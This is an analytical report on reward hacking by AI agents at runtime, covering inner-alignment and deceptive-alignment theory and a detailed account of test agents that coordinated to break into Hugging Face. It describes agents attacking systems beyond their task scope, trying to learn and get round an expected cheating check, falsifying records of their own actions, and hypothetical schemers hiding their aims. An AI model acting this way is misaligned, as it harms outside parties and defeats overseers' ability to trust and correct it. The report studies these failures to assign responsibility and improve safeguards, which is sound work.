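Interpretability could help separate the model's intent from the scaffold's selection if researchers measured a feature in every draft, not just the ones the scaffold returns. The feature should indicate that the model is knowingly about to break the rules. A "task badness" feature wouldn't be suitable, since a model can struggle without intending to cheat. Better candidates may exist, because Anthropic reports interpretability evidence that Claude Mythos 5 is aware that some of its reckless actions are transgressive as it takes them.

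Let p be the share of drafts that are hacks and P the share of returned drafts that are hacks. Let a be the share of hacks with the feature and b the share of honest drafts with it. If the evaluator doesn't otherwise favour drafts with the feature, then

feature rate in returned drafts − feature rate in all drafts = (P − p)(a − b)

The first bracket is how much selection increases hacking, and the second is how much more common the feature is in hacks than in honest drafts. The table gives three invented cases in which the scaffold picks the best of 1,000 drafts and hacks always score highest. The feature appears in 2% of honest drafts and 90% of deliberate hacks, but is no more common in accidental hacks than in honest drafts.

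| Case | Hacks among all drafts | Hacks among returned drafts | Feature in all drafts | Feature in returned drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare accidents | 0.1% | 63% | 2% | 2% |
| Rare deliberate hacks | 0.1% | 63% | 2.1% | 58% |
| Common deliberate hacks | 60% | 100% | 55% | 90% |

If hacks are rare accidents, most returned programs are hacks but the feature is no more common than before selection, so selection has produced the high hack rate without any intent in the network. If hacks are rare but deliberate, the intent comes from the network, and selection makes deliberate hacks common among the programs users receive. Someone who examined only those programs could wrongly conclude that the model usually tries to cheat. In the last case, where the model does usually try to cheat, the feature is common before the scaffold selects anything.

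The researcher would have to measure the feature before the model writes the hack, so that the measurement doesn't just reflect the finished text. She should also check the feature on known examples, such as tables the model wrote on request after being told that such tables broke the rules, and honest mistakes that scored well. If the feature doesn't distinguish between these, finding it as often in the returned drafts as in all drafts would mean very little. As another control, she could have the returned drafts chosen at random, in which case the feature should be about as common in them as in all drafts.

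A researcher would need many drafts to study rare hacks. At a rate of 0.1%, 100 batches of 1,000 drafts would contain about 100 hacks, and the scaffold would return about 63 of them. That is enough to distinguish a feature that appears in 90% of hacks from one that appears in 2%, although the researcher would also need access to the model's activations.

A self-refinement loop needs a different comparison because each draft depends on the ones before it. The researcher could save the context just before a hack and sample many next attempts from it, some with the real scores and some with shuffled ones. If both the feature and the hack were more common with the real scores, the feedback would have helped produce the intent. If only the hack was more common, the feedback might have led the model to a high-scoring mistake, as a wrong test result can.

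## What does each answer mean for inner-alignment theory?

Inner-alignment theory tries to explain how a network could acquire an objective during training, and why that objective might differ from the one the developers trained for. Runtime hacking happens after training has stopped, so how much of the theory applies depends on where the optimizer is. Most of it applies if the network is the optimizer. If the selection code or the whole loop is the optimizer, some of the arguments fail and others change.

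### Specifying the wrong objective and learning the wrong one

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer by its internal search and describe two optimizers. The base optimizer is the learning algorithm that adjusts the network's weights, and the base objective is the criterion it uses, such as average reward. If the trained network runs its own search, it is a mesa-optimizer, and whatever it searches for is its mesa-objective. Programmers write the base objective, but the mesa-objective comes from training, which settles on whichever one happens to perform well.

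Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent trained to reach doors in a maze. Every door is red during training, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. In a new maze with blue doors and other red objects, an agent with the second objective will skilfully go to the wrong place. They call such an agent pseudo-aligned, because its objective agrees with the base objective on the training data but not elsewhere.

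This is an inner alignment problem, a gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective, whereas an outer alignment problem is a gap between the base objective and what the programmers want. Suppose the base objective is to find a door, but the programmers want the agent to leave the maze and some doors lead nowhere. An agent that always finds a door has learned the base objective correctly but may not leave the maze.

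### Where a runtime score fits

Runtime hacking adds another objective, the score that the system receives in use.

| Objective | In the compiler example | Who or what sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Intended goal | A compiler that works | The person who sets the task |
| Base objective | Reward on coding tasks during training | The company that trains the model |
| Mesa-objective, if there is one | Perhaps correct programs, passing tests or high scores | Training, indirectly |
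| Runtime score | The pass rate on the visible tests | Whoever builds the evaluator |

The gap between a working compiler and the visible tests looks like an outer-alignment failure, since someone chose a score that a lookup table can satisfy. But nobody trained the network on those particular tests. If the network is the optimizer, the explanation includes both the flaw in the tests and the network's readiness to exploit them, which it learned in training.

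That readiness can come from either kind of failure. In the Qwen3 4B experiment, the training reward function rewarded hacks, because the model could replace the function that tested its programs. A model that learned to earn this reward may have had no inner alignment problem, because its objective could have matched the base objective, which was wrong.

Suppose the training tests were so thorough that only correct programs passed. "Pass the tests" and "write a correct program" would then earn the same reward, like the door and the red object, and the network might learn the first. If it later exploited a new evaluator, whether that was an inner failure would depend on what we take the base objective to be. It would be an inner failure if the objective were to satisfy the thorough tests used in training, but not if it were to satisfy whatever evaluator is in use. This question doesn't arise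 in the maze, because the scoring rule stays the same when the doors change colour.

For a developer, checking whether training ever rewarded similar hacks is more useful. If it did, she should correct the reward. If it didn't, she needs training tasks on which the two objectives disagree, an approach Hubinger and colleagues discuss as a form of adversarial training. Chen and colleagues' retraining worked roughly this way, since their examples included wrong test results that a correct program would fail.

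### Gradient descent inside a network

The strongest evidence that trained networks run an optimization process of their own comes from work on in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its context. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023), von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next element of artificial number sequences. The trained networks appeared to perform gradient descent on the data in the context. Gradient descent, which is also how developers usually train networks, repeatedly adjusts numbers in the direction that reduces an error. Here the network's weights stay fixed, and the numbers that change belong to a small temporary model that exists only in the network's activations.

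A one-dimensional case shows how this works. Suppose the context contains 1, 2, 4, and each number is Φ times the one before. The network has to work out Φ, which is really 2. The error of a guess is

L(Φ) = ½(2 − Φ × 1)² + ½(4 − Φ × 2)²

If Φ starts at 0, the error is 10 and its slope is −(2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = −10. Gradient descent moves against the slope, so a step of size 0.1 changes Φ from 0 to 1 and reduces the error to 2.5. The prediction for the number after 4 is then 1 × 4 = 4. A second step would raise Φ to 1.5, and further steps would bring the prediction close to the right answer, 8.

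An attention layer, the main component of a transformer, can reach the same prediction without computing Φ. The layer compares the current item with earlier ones and adds up information from them, weighting closer matches more heavily. Here it multiplies the current number, 4, by the earlier numbers 1 and 2, which gives weights of 4 and 8. It then multiplies each weight by the number that came next and adds the results: 4 × 2 + 8 × 4 = 40. Scaling by the step size of 0.1 gives 4, as before. Von Oswald and colleagues prove that one layer of simplified attention, with suitable parameters, also performs this step for sequences of vectors.

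The proof assumes that each position in the sequence holds both the current element and the previous one. Ordinary sequences don't come in that form, but the trained networks learned to produce it. After training, the researchers could recover the previous element almost perfectly from the output of the first attention layer. This makes the account more convincing, because it confirms a prediction that could have failed.

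Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers*, asked when training arrives at these weights. They studied a single layer of simplified attention, with starting weights of a special diagonal form. They proved that the trained network performs one step of gradient descent if the first element of each sequence meets certain statistical conditions, for example if its coordinates are independent with an average of zero. They also proved that without those conditions or further restrictions on the weights, the trained network generally doesn't perform ordinary gradient descent.

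Even a network that performs the gradient step may predict badly. When the first element came from a standard normal distribution, the network learned the step but couldn't recover the true rule. The small example suggests why. With a step size of 0.2, one step gives the correct Φ = 2 for 1, 2, 4, but it gives Φ = 18 for 3, 6, 12, which follows the same rule. A network that takes one step of a fixed size can be accurate only if the numbers in its context have a predictable size.

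*Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) extends this account to logistic regression, which predicts the probability of a category. It also cites a 2024 finding that gives reason to doubt the account. Inputs designed to mislead one transformer on linear regression often fail to mislead another transformer or a classical learning algorithm. If they all ran the same algorithm, the same inputs should mislead them all.

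*The Alchemy of Thought* (2026) found that in-context learning behaves like gradient descent but also like a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a new case by copying the most similar examples. A nearest-neighbour classifier doesn't adjust anything to reduce an error, so behaving like gradient descent isn't enough to show that a network is optimizing. *When Context Sticks* (2026) describes other explanations for in-context learning, including Bayesian inference and induction heads, which are attention circuits that match patterns in the context. *MesaNet* (2025) builds optimization into the network's design and reports the best or second-best average score on tests of in-context recall. This suggests that the mechanism is useful, but doesn't show that ordinary training produces it.

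### From fitting data to pursuing a score

A network that fits a regression is very different from one that pursues a score. In the number example, the objective is prediction error on data already in the context. Nothing the network does changes the data, and the temporary model disappears with the context. Von Oswald and colleagues reasonably use "mesa-optimizer" for a mechanism that the network acquired through training, but Hubinger and colleagues are most concerned about objectives and search procedures that generalize to the real world.

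Suppose a coding agent's context contains three attempts, scoring 20%, 30% and 90%, and the agent edited a test file only in the third. A network could fit these data and predict that editing test files raises the score. The prediction is accurate and does no harm by itself. A developer might ask for it to find weaknesses in her evaluator. The prediction leads to a hack only if something turns it into an action.

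A system could pursue higher scores because the model has learned a tendency to raise them, because a system prompt tells the model to maximise its score, or because the scaffold has the model predict the score of each possible edit and then carries out the edit with the highest prediction. In the last case, the network learns from the context and the scaffold supplies the goal. Gradient descent in the forward pass therefore supports the coupled-system answer about as well as the network answer.

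A network can also raise a score without comparing options. In *Selection vs Control*, Demski objects that the theory of mesa-optimization covers selection but not control. A network might have learned only to change whatever the last error message mentions. Such a network would have no mesa-objective in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, so the inner alignment problem as they define it wouldn't arise, but its developer would have much the same problem if it rewrote the tests.

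Search is arguably more dangerous than a fixed rule, because a system that searches can find a new hack when someone blocks the old one, whereas a fixed rule can't adapt by itself. However, this difference is smaller in a feedback loop. If the developer protects the test file, the next error message will be about something else, and the same simple rule will lead the agent to change that. After ten turns, the agent may have found an exploit that the rule would never have produced in one turn.

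### Does training on reward produce a model that wants reward?

Alex Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that training a model with reward usually doesn't make it seek reward. In his account, reward strengthens whatever processing led to it. Suppose a trainer presses a reward button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin. This strengthens the robot's routines for recognising rubbish, picking it up and dropping it in the bin. If the robot later discovers the button, it has no particular reason to press it, because no thoughts about the button have ever been rewarded.

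Turner argues that training selects equally for anything that reliably comes with reward, such as a clean floor, so selecting for agents that get a lot of reward need not produce agents that want reward. Evolution selected organisms for genetic fitness, but people don't generally make fitness their goal.

Turner's claim is no reason to expect less hacking. He defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. If training rewarded a model for passing tests, it would strengthen any routine that passes them, including one that stores the expected outputs in a lookup table. The model could then write lookup tables constantly without wanting reward, so Turner's argument fits the habit explanation of runtime hacking well.

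The argument is weaker for language models than for robots. Turner limits it to policy-gradient methods that don't use a model of the environment, and says he hasn't analysed how pretraining a language model would change the result. A pretrained model has already been trained on text about rewards and graders. If, early in reinforcement learning, it reasons about what a grader will reward and then scores well, training can strengthen that reasoning. *When is reward ever the optimization target* also reports an objection from the writer Gwern, who thinks reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms.

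Højmark and colleagues found that o3 became more responsive to graders. This gives the objection some support, although a model might please a grader as a means to something else.

*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up to a 2025 proposal by Mallen and Shlegeris, explains why this difference in motive matters. The proposal considers which patterns of thinking would cause training to keep them, and describes three that would behave alike in training:

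- **Fitness-seekers** want reward, or influence once the model is in use, for its own sake.
- **Schemers** want that influence in order to achieve some long-term goal.
- **Kludges** pursue a collection of proxies that training rewarded, such as hard-coding test cases or flattering users.

Reward-seekers, kludges and schemers would all hack during training when hacking was rewarded, but they would probably behave differently afterwards. A capable reward-seeker would look for new ways to score well, while a kludge would probably not try anything very different from what worked in training. A schemer might hide its aims until it could take control from the people overseeing it. The follow-up concedes that the model leaves out reflection and deliberation, which may be the main influence on AI systems' motivations.

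Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose in *The Persona Selection Model* that a language model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. If they are right, looking for a single mesa-objective in the weights may be a mistake. A context full of failed attempts and successful cheats might bring out a different character than an empty context would.

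### Goals in readable text

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023), are more optimistic. A language agent in their sense calls a language model repeatedly and stores its goals as text that people can read. They argue that this design helps with misspecified rewards, goals that generalize badly after training, and systems that nobody can interpret. A developer can write "a compiler that works on any valid C program" as the goal instead of inventing a numerical reward, and can read the stored text later to check that the goal hasn't changed.

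This argument assumes that the model pursues the goal in the file. The agent that produced the lookup table had a written specification but still worked towards the visible tests. METR's instructions not to cheat had almost no effect on o3 in one task. A commenter on Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's essay raised a related worry. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, had been concerned about attacks on the underlying model in a similar design, but the commenter found no comparable discussion for language agents.

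Readable goals help more when the hack comes from the text, as with the keyword-filled prompt Wahi reported. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's argument is therefore stronger when the scaffold or the loop is responsible than when the network has learned a goal that nobody wrote down.

### What remains of the theory under each answer

If the optimizer is in the network, the distinction between inner and outer alignment still applies, but success at one can make the other worse. As o3 became more responsive to graders, its behaviour may have moved closer to the objective its training rewarded. That would be an improvement in inner alignment but worse for users, because a grader's approval isn't what they want.

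On the selection answer, the network doesn't need an objective. Turner's argument doesn't apply to the selection code, because code that returns the highest-scoring draft does target the score. Hubinger and colleagues discuss a similar design, in which programmers combine a hard-coded search with a learned model of the objective. They think this avoids some kinds of pseudo-alignment, since training selects the learned part only for accurate predictions, but those predictions can still be wrong on unfamiliar inputs. A reward model that has learned to recognise keywords instead of good explanations has the same kind of flaw as the agent that looks for red objects, so the inner-alignment problem is now in the evaluator.

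The coupled-system answer fits the theory least well. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish between a network that internalises the base objective, which training has made its own goal, and one that only models it, having learned what the objective is. They note that a network can get information about the objective through its inputs, and that the result may be less stable. A feedback loop always works through the inputs, so the network might behave as though it were pursuing a score in one run and show no sign of it in the next, when the score is no longer in the context.

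### Can an objective outlast a single run?

An objective that disappears at the end of each run matters most for deceptive alignment, in which a network behaves well during training so that it can pursue a different objective later. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with an agent in a small grid. Training rewards the agent for reaching corner A, but the agent's objective is to reach corner B. It will run five times, and training can change it only after the first run and after the second. If it goes to B in the first run, training will change its objective to A, and it will have reached B only once. If it goes to A in the first two runs, it can go to B in the other three.

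"Risks from Learned Optimization" proposes that an agent must meet three conditions to be deceptively aligned. Its objective must extend across updates to its weights, it must know roughly what objective training is selecting it for, and it must expect the threat of modification to end. Runtime feedback could easily satisfy the second condition, since the model can learn from its scores what the evaluator rewards, but the first is harder to meet.

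To meet this condition, an objective has to exist in later runs and concern what happens in them. "Score well on the current task" could stay in the weights for years, but in any one run it gives the model no reason to try to affect the next.

**A loop without memory** can't carry an objective from one run to the next, because the scaffold discards the context at the end of each run. An agent could still be deceptive within a long run. If a monitor checks the first two of five turns and stops the run when it finds a hack, an agent that hacks immediately gets one inflated score, while one that waits until the third turn gets three. An objective in the weights doesn't need memory to persist between runs. The agent in the grid needs only to know the rules and recognise whether it is still in training, and it would reason the same way each time.

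**Stored memory** could carry an objective, but most notes would record facts, such as "the visible tests check only the listed inputs", or methods, such as "store the expected outputs". Roth and colleagues' Wordle players seem to have carried something like this from game to game within one context. To support deceptive alignment, a note would have to be more like "get the highest total score over all future tasks, and write honest programs while anyone is reviewing them". Hubinger and colleagues point out that the agent needn't be literally the same one throughout, because a series of successors linked by weight updates is enough. A series of runs linked by a memory file is similar, with edits to the file replacing weight updates.

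This is a thought experiment, and it isn't clear why a model would write such a note. A scaffold that kept only the notes from high-scoring runs might preserve one by accident, as Wahi's scaffold promoted a broken prompt. But a person could read the note and delete it, which is an advantage over an objective in the weights. The note would also have to keep affecting the model's behavior. According to the follow-up to Mallen and Shlegeris's proposal, AI systems' motivations can be expected to change during use as their memory and communication improve, but current systems tend to stop working well in very long contexts, where their errors often accumulate.

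**A trained tendency** lasts as long as the weights do, but its implications depend on whether it has an aim beyond the current task. A habit of writing lookup tables has no aim beyond the current program. A goal of scoring well might extend further, but Qi and colleagues found no evidence that Hacker-Opus's goal included reward after the current episode. According to Hubinger and colleagues, a system like that has no reason to protect its objective from training, so it should hack whenever hacking increases its reward. It would be easier to catch than a deceptive system. Hacker-Opus did behave well when no grader was visible, but a simpler explanation than concealment is that it had nothing to gain from hacking.

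An experimenter could test for a longer-lasting goal by giving a model an easy hack and convincing it that using the hack now would lead to retraining that would stop it from hacking five later tasks. A model that cares only about its current score should use the hack anyway, while one that cares about its total score should wait.

The same test could show whether the model and a memory file together have an objective that neither has alone. The weights might incline the model to pursue whatever score the context describes, and the file might describe that score as the total over a whole project. If the model waited when it had the file and took the hack when the experimenter removed the file, the longer-term objective would depend on both. Retraining the model or deleting the file might then be enough to remove that objective.

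## Who is responsible when the system hacks?

Knowing which part of a system did the optimizing doesn't tell us who is to blame or who should pay for the damage. These are three separate questions for the customer who lost work because of the lookup-table compiler.

- **Causal contribution:** would the hack have happened if this part of the system had been different?
- **Moral blame:** did someone who could have prevented it know, or should they have known, that it might happen?
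- **Legal liability:** does the law make someone compensate the customer or pay a penalty?

Causal, moral and legal responsibility for a hack can fall on different people. Codex filled its table by running GCC, so whoever installed GCC on that machine helped cause the hack, but nobody would blame them for installing a compiler. A court might also make the system's seller pay even if the seller had taken all reasonable care.

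At least four parties could be responsible. The model developer trains the network, the scaffold builder writes the code around it, and the evaluator's author decides what earns a high score. The deployer chooses to run the system on a particular task and decides what access it has to other computers. One company can fill several of these roles.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether an agent can exploit a specified software flaw. An agent proves success by submitting a secret string called a flag. OpenAI wrote in its technical report on the incident, published that August, that it had disabled some safeguards to measure the models' maximum capabilities.

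Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) give the most detailed outside account in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR and the third for Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 found a way to communicate through an internal server and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, during which agents downloaded four private code repositories.

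An internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be very persistent, ran about 95% of the agents involved. GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, ran the rest.

Many of these agents had tasks they couldn't complete honestly. OpenAI reports that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. Those tasks make up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board.

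The agents soon worked out how to produce flags without exploiting the specified flaw. They could have submitted these flags and received full marks. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that a scorer would check their transcripts and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. As far as Wijk and colleagues could establish, OpenAI had never switched on such a check. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could get round the check they expected.

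If the agents had known this, they might have submitted their flags and stopped. So the paper's description of the check probably contributed to the break-in, but it would be absurd to blame the benchmark's authors for describing a safeguard against cheating.

OpenAI describes the motive slightly differently, saying the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 attackers that joined at the busiest time. Understanding or reaching the scorer was the main motive for about 60%, and finding solutions or other agents' transcripts was the main motive for about 30%. Most of the 100 showed some interest in both, so the two accounts overlap. The classifications are uncertain because the investigators had no time to check them carefully and the classifying agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation.

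### What each answer implies about fault

If the optimizer is the network, the fault is in the training. The agents understood the rules. Their instructions allowed them to exploit only the specified flaw, and many wrote that the attack was out of scope. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." At least one agent refused to take part, but the investigators found none that tried to alert a human.

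OpenAI found a likely source of this behaviour in its training records. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward. Such cheating became more common over the training runs, as did probing of systems outside the task. This is strong evidence that OpenAI's training process is at fault, but it comes only from OpenAI, and the agreed scope of the METR investigation excluded how the behaviour arose in training.

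The selection answer fits less well, because no code compared the agents' outputs and kept the best. But running more agents may have had a similar effect to drawing more samples in best-of-N, because only one agent had to find working Hugging Face credentials for hundreds to use them. Whoever decides how many agents to run, and for how long, can therefore share the responsibility. OpenAI found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join the message board.

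The coupled-system answer fits best. Impossible tasks led agents to explore, a shared server let them find each other, and they shared their discoveries through messages. The share of agents on the board who joined the attack rose from about 20% to over 90% after one agent confirmed a way in. The feedback was other agents' discoveries rather than scores, because each agent's run ended before the scorer ran.

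OpenAI later built a test of how often a model attacks systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, the rate could be more than 100 times lower when the model ran with the scaffold and system prompt from OpenAI's products instead of the plainer research set-up. The production prompt may be suppressing a tendency that is still in the weights. A change to either the model or the scaffold might have prevented the hack, as in the swap experiments, where the two interacted.

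In this case, whether the optimizer is the model, the scaffold or the feedback loop makes little difference to who was at fault, because OpenAI trained the model, built the scaffold, and configured and ran the evaluation. Flaws in the server software and in Hugging Face's systems also contributed, as did users who had left their credentials exposed online. But leaving a system vulnerable doesn't transfer the intruder's responsibility to those who left it that way, and Hugging Face hadn't agreed to be part of the test.

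### What OpenAI knew beforehand

The case for blaming OpenAI depends heavily on what its staff knew. Agents in training began leaving messages for each other in May. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents working on ExploitGym. The on-call staff advised there was no need to stop the run.

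On 5 July, after the server failed, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the server, blocked the route the agents had used and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. By the next day, agents had set up a new message board. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response hadn't yet understood the significance of the first board.

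Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. In OpenAI's defence, a hacking benchmark will naturally set off security alerts, and the warnings look clearer in hindsight. This defence is reasonable for the decision in June but much weaker for July, when responders knew that agents had taken over a server that wasn't one of their targets. Even if the people who approved the restart didn't know what another team had seen in May, the company is at fault for not passing that information on.

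### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's response includes changes to every part of the system. Some were complete when it published the report, and others were still in progress.

| Part | Changes |
|---|---|
| Model | Shut down the research model; reward aligned behaviour more consistently in training; set thresholds for intervening in a training run |
| Environment | Run high-risk agents in isolated virtual machines; cut off most network access; restrict or replace shared services |
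| Monitoring | Use automated monitors to read agents' reasoning and actions during training and evaluation; page staff about severe alerts |
| Incident response | Define which behaviour staff must escalate and who can stop a run |

OpenAI estimates that the new monitors would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach, but it made that estimate after it knew what to look for.

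Removing the shared server reliably closes one route, but the same model might look for another. Retraining could reduce that tendency wherever the model runs, but it is harder to verify. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded alignment had failed as much as security, which is a good reason to make both changes.

The Decoder reports that METR has called for independent investigations into whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the planned fixes would work. Wijk and colleagues couldn't answer these questions because the scope they agreed with OpenAI didn't include them. OpenAI could also redact non-public information from their report, but they state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it.

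### When the test itself is misconfigured

Configuration errors can make it harder to assign blame. On 8 May, OpenAI gave an agent in training a spreadsheet task that depended on several online documents, but blocked its internet access. Nobody had intended the task to be impossible. After a long search for a solution, the agent tried unsuccessfully to get online by attacking an internal server. Both the faulty task and the agent's conduct contributed to the attempt.

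OpenAI isn't the only company with such problems. Wijk and colleagues mention reports of improvised message boards in incidents involving other companies' agents.

A human security tester is a useful comparison. Suppose a company hires a tester to break into its computers but mistakenly gives him another company's address. If he has no way of knowing about the mistake, the company that hired him is at fault. If he sees the other company's customer records and carries on, he is also at fault, even though the wrong address led him there.

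The same distinction applies to an agent. If a test's instructions wrongly say that every reachable computer belongs to a simulation, and the agent sees nothing to suggest otherwise, correcting the configuration would probably be enough. If the agent instead notices that a computer is real and attacks it anyway, as Hacker-Opus did in Anthropic's simulations, the correction would prevent that attack but leave the agent's tendency to behave this way in place.

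An investigator could tell these cases apart by recreating the faulty test in a sealed environment and adding clear signs that the target belongs to someone else. If the agent stops, the original error explains most of what happened, but if it continues, the model's developer also has something to fix.

Neither failure excuses the other. A company that tests a model's hacking ability should expect to make configuration mistakes, so its containment shouldn't depend on the model behaving well.

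### Should the task get the blame first?

Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026), in *BenchShield*, propose a system for deciding whether an agent cheated on a benchmark. It records the steps between the agent's work and its score, including which protected files the agent could see or change and where the score came from. It then gives one of four verdicts:

- **Checked:** the evidence shows that the run passed the required checks.
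- **VectorExposed:** the task has a loophole, but there is no evidence that the agent used it.
- **AgentViolation:** the records show that the agent used a forbidden route or tried to.
- **Inconclusive:** the evidence is missing or contradictory, or the system can't interpret it.

In effect, BenchShield treats a loophole as the task's fault unless there is evidence against the agent. In one task, agents had to work out which telecom records belonged to the same customer. One agent wrote a program to match the records, while another found the hidden answers online and copied them. Both had the same loophole available and received the same reward, so neither fact could show which agent had cheated.

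Zheng and colleagues tested the system on 144 runs. The table shows the 110 in which the task had a loophole.

| Type of run | Agent blamed | Only task blamed | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 honest runs | 3 | 37 | 10 |
| 60 runs with a deliberate exploit | 50 | 2 | 8 |

Blaming the agent whenever a loophole existed would have meant flagging all 50 honest runs as exploits. Even BenchShield's error rate could matter when cheating is rare. If 50 of 1,000 runs on such tasks were exploits, then at the rates in the table, BenchShield would correctly flag about 42 of them but also flag 57 honest runs, so more than half of its flags would be wrong. The sample is too small to give precise rates, but the calculation supports requiring good evidence before blaming an agent.

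This default also encourages benchmark authors to fix their tasks, which can take little work. In the benchmarks that Zheng and colleagues studied, running the scorer in a separate environment would have removed 82% to 95% of the exposed routes in four of their seven categories. No form of isolation helped when the scorer's standard was too weak.

The drawback is that an agent can escape blame when the evidence is incomplete, and a capable agent might arrange for this to happen. At Hugging Face, about 7% of the agents in the transcripts had falsified some record of their own actions, though only in small tests as far as the investigators could tell. BenchShield gathers much of its evidence outside the agent's workspace, but its current version reconstructs the agent's commands from a log of tool calls, so similar falsification might mislead it.

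The AgentViolation verdict also covers the agent as a whole, so it doesn't distinguish a model that chose a forbidden route from a scaffold that directed the model there. It shouldn't clear the task's author either. In the Hugging Face case, the benchmark contained impossible tasks and the agents knowingly broke the rules, and an investigator should report both.

### What the law says

The European Union's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) assigns duties by role. A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority for professional purposes. If a software company builds a coding agent on another company's model and sells it to a bank, the model's developer is the model provider, the software company is the system provider and the bank is the deployer. Whoever writes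 the evaluator has no separate role unless they also fit one of these definitions.

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Providers must give companies that build on their models enough information to understand what the models can and can't do. Providers of models that pose systemic risk must also assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

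It is less clear how the Act applies to the break-in. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI never intended to release the research model, and the test reached the real world only by accident. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, was already publicly available.

Under the revised Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853), a person harmed by a defective product can claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was careless. The directive treats software, including AI, as a product. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products placed on the market after that date. The maker of a component can also be liable if the component was defective and made the whole product defective. A model inside a coding agent could be such a component.

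When several companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them, and the companies can then divide it among themselves. If technical complexity makes the defect or its cause excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume either one when the claimant shows that it is likely. An injured person might therefore win without proving whether the optimizer was the model, the scaffold or the loop.

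The directive compensates only natural persons, for injury, damage to property, or lost or corrupted data, and it excludes data used for professional purposes. Hugging Face therefore couldn't use it to recover its own losses, and a professional programmer couldn't use it to claim for work files that the lookup-table compiler had ruined. Either might still have a claim under contract or other national law.

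The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, is investigating Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reported the subpoenas in mid-October. According to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*, each is more than 50 pages long and covers safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, and the FTC also intends to question executives under oath. A subpoena requires a company to hand over evidence but doesn't mean that it broke the law.

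The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had suggested a month earlier that developers should be liable for harm when they instruct agents in cybersecurity tests that end in hacks. This rule would be simple to apply, because nobody would have to find the optimizer first. It would also give companies a reason to contain their tests better, though liability that is too broad could discourage some useful tests.

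### Does blaming the whole system leave nobody responsible?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines can create a responsibility gap, because their makers and operators can't fully predict or control what the machines do. The coupled-system answer seems to make this worse. Suppose four companies supply the model, the scaffold, the evaluator and the service that runs them, and the system hacks only when all four are combined. The model's developer can show that the model behaves well in other scaffolds, and the scaffold's builder can show that the scaffold is safe with other models. The evaluator's author can show that honest agents get fair scores, and the deployer can say that it only connected products that others had tested.

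Even if all of these statements are true, they don't show that nobody is responsible. If the hack needed all four parts, a change to any one of them would have prevented it. Each company must therefore explain why it didn't make such a change, and the answer depends on what it knew, what it controlled and how much prevention would have cost.

A stronger worry is that when everyone is partly responsible, each company may do less and rely on the others. Specific duties would help where general statements about shared responsibility wouldn't, because an investigator can check whether each company carried out its own.

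| Party | What it controls | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training and weights | Look for training tasks that reward hacking; tell buyers about known tendencies and the scaffolds used in testing |
| Scaffold builder | Prompts, tools, memory and selection rules | Give agents only the access they need; keep records that agents can't alter |
| Evaluator's author | What earns a high score | Check that honest success is possible; publish and fix known loopholes |
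| Deployer | Where, when and for how long the system runs | Test the assembled system; act on warnings; be able to stop it |

For hacks that depend on the whole loop, the deployer's duty to test the assembled system matters most, since the other parties may never see that system run. This duty should depend on how much access the deployer gives the agent and on the deployer's resources, since a small business can't test an agent as thoroughly as a large AI company can. If a company sells the model and scaffold as a finished product, it should do most of this testing before the sale.

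ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its target programs were impossible to exploit in the intended way. Whoever writes an evaluator should publish such an estimate. A company that uses the benchmark can then remove the doubtful tasks or tell its agents that they may report a task as impossible. A similar option reduced cheating in ImpossibleBench, though not equally for every model.

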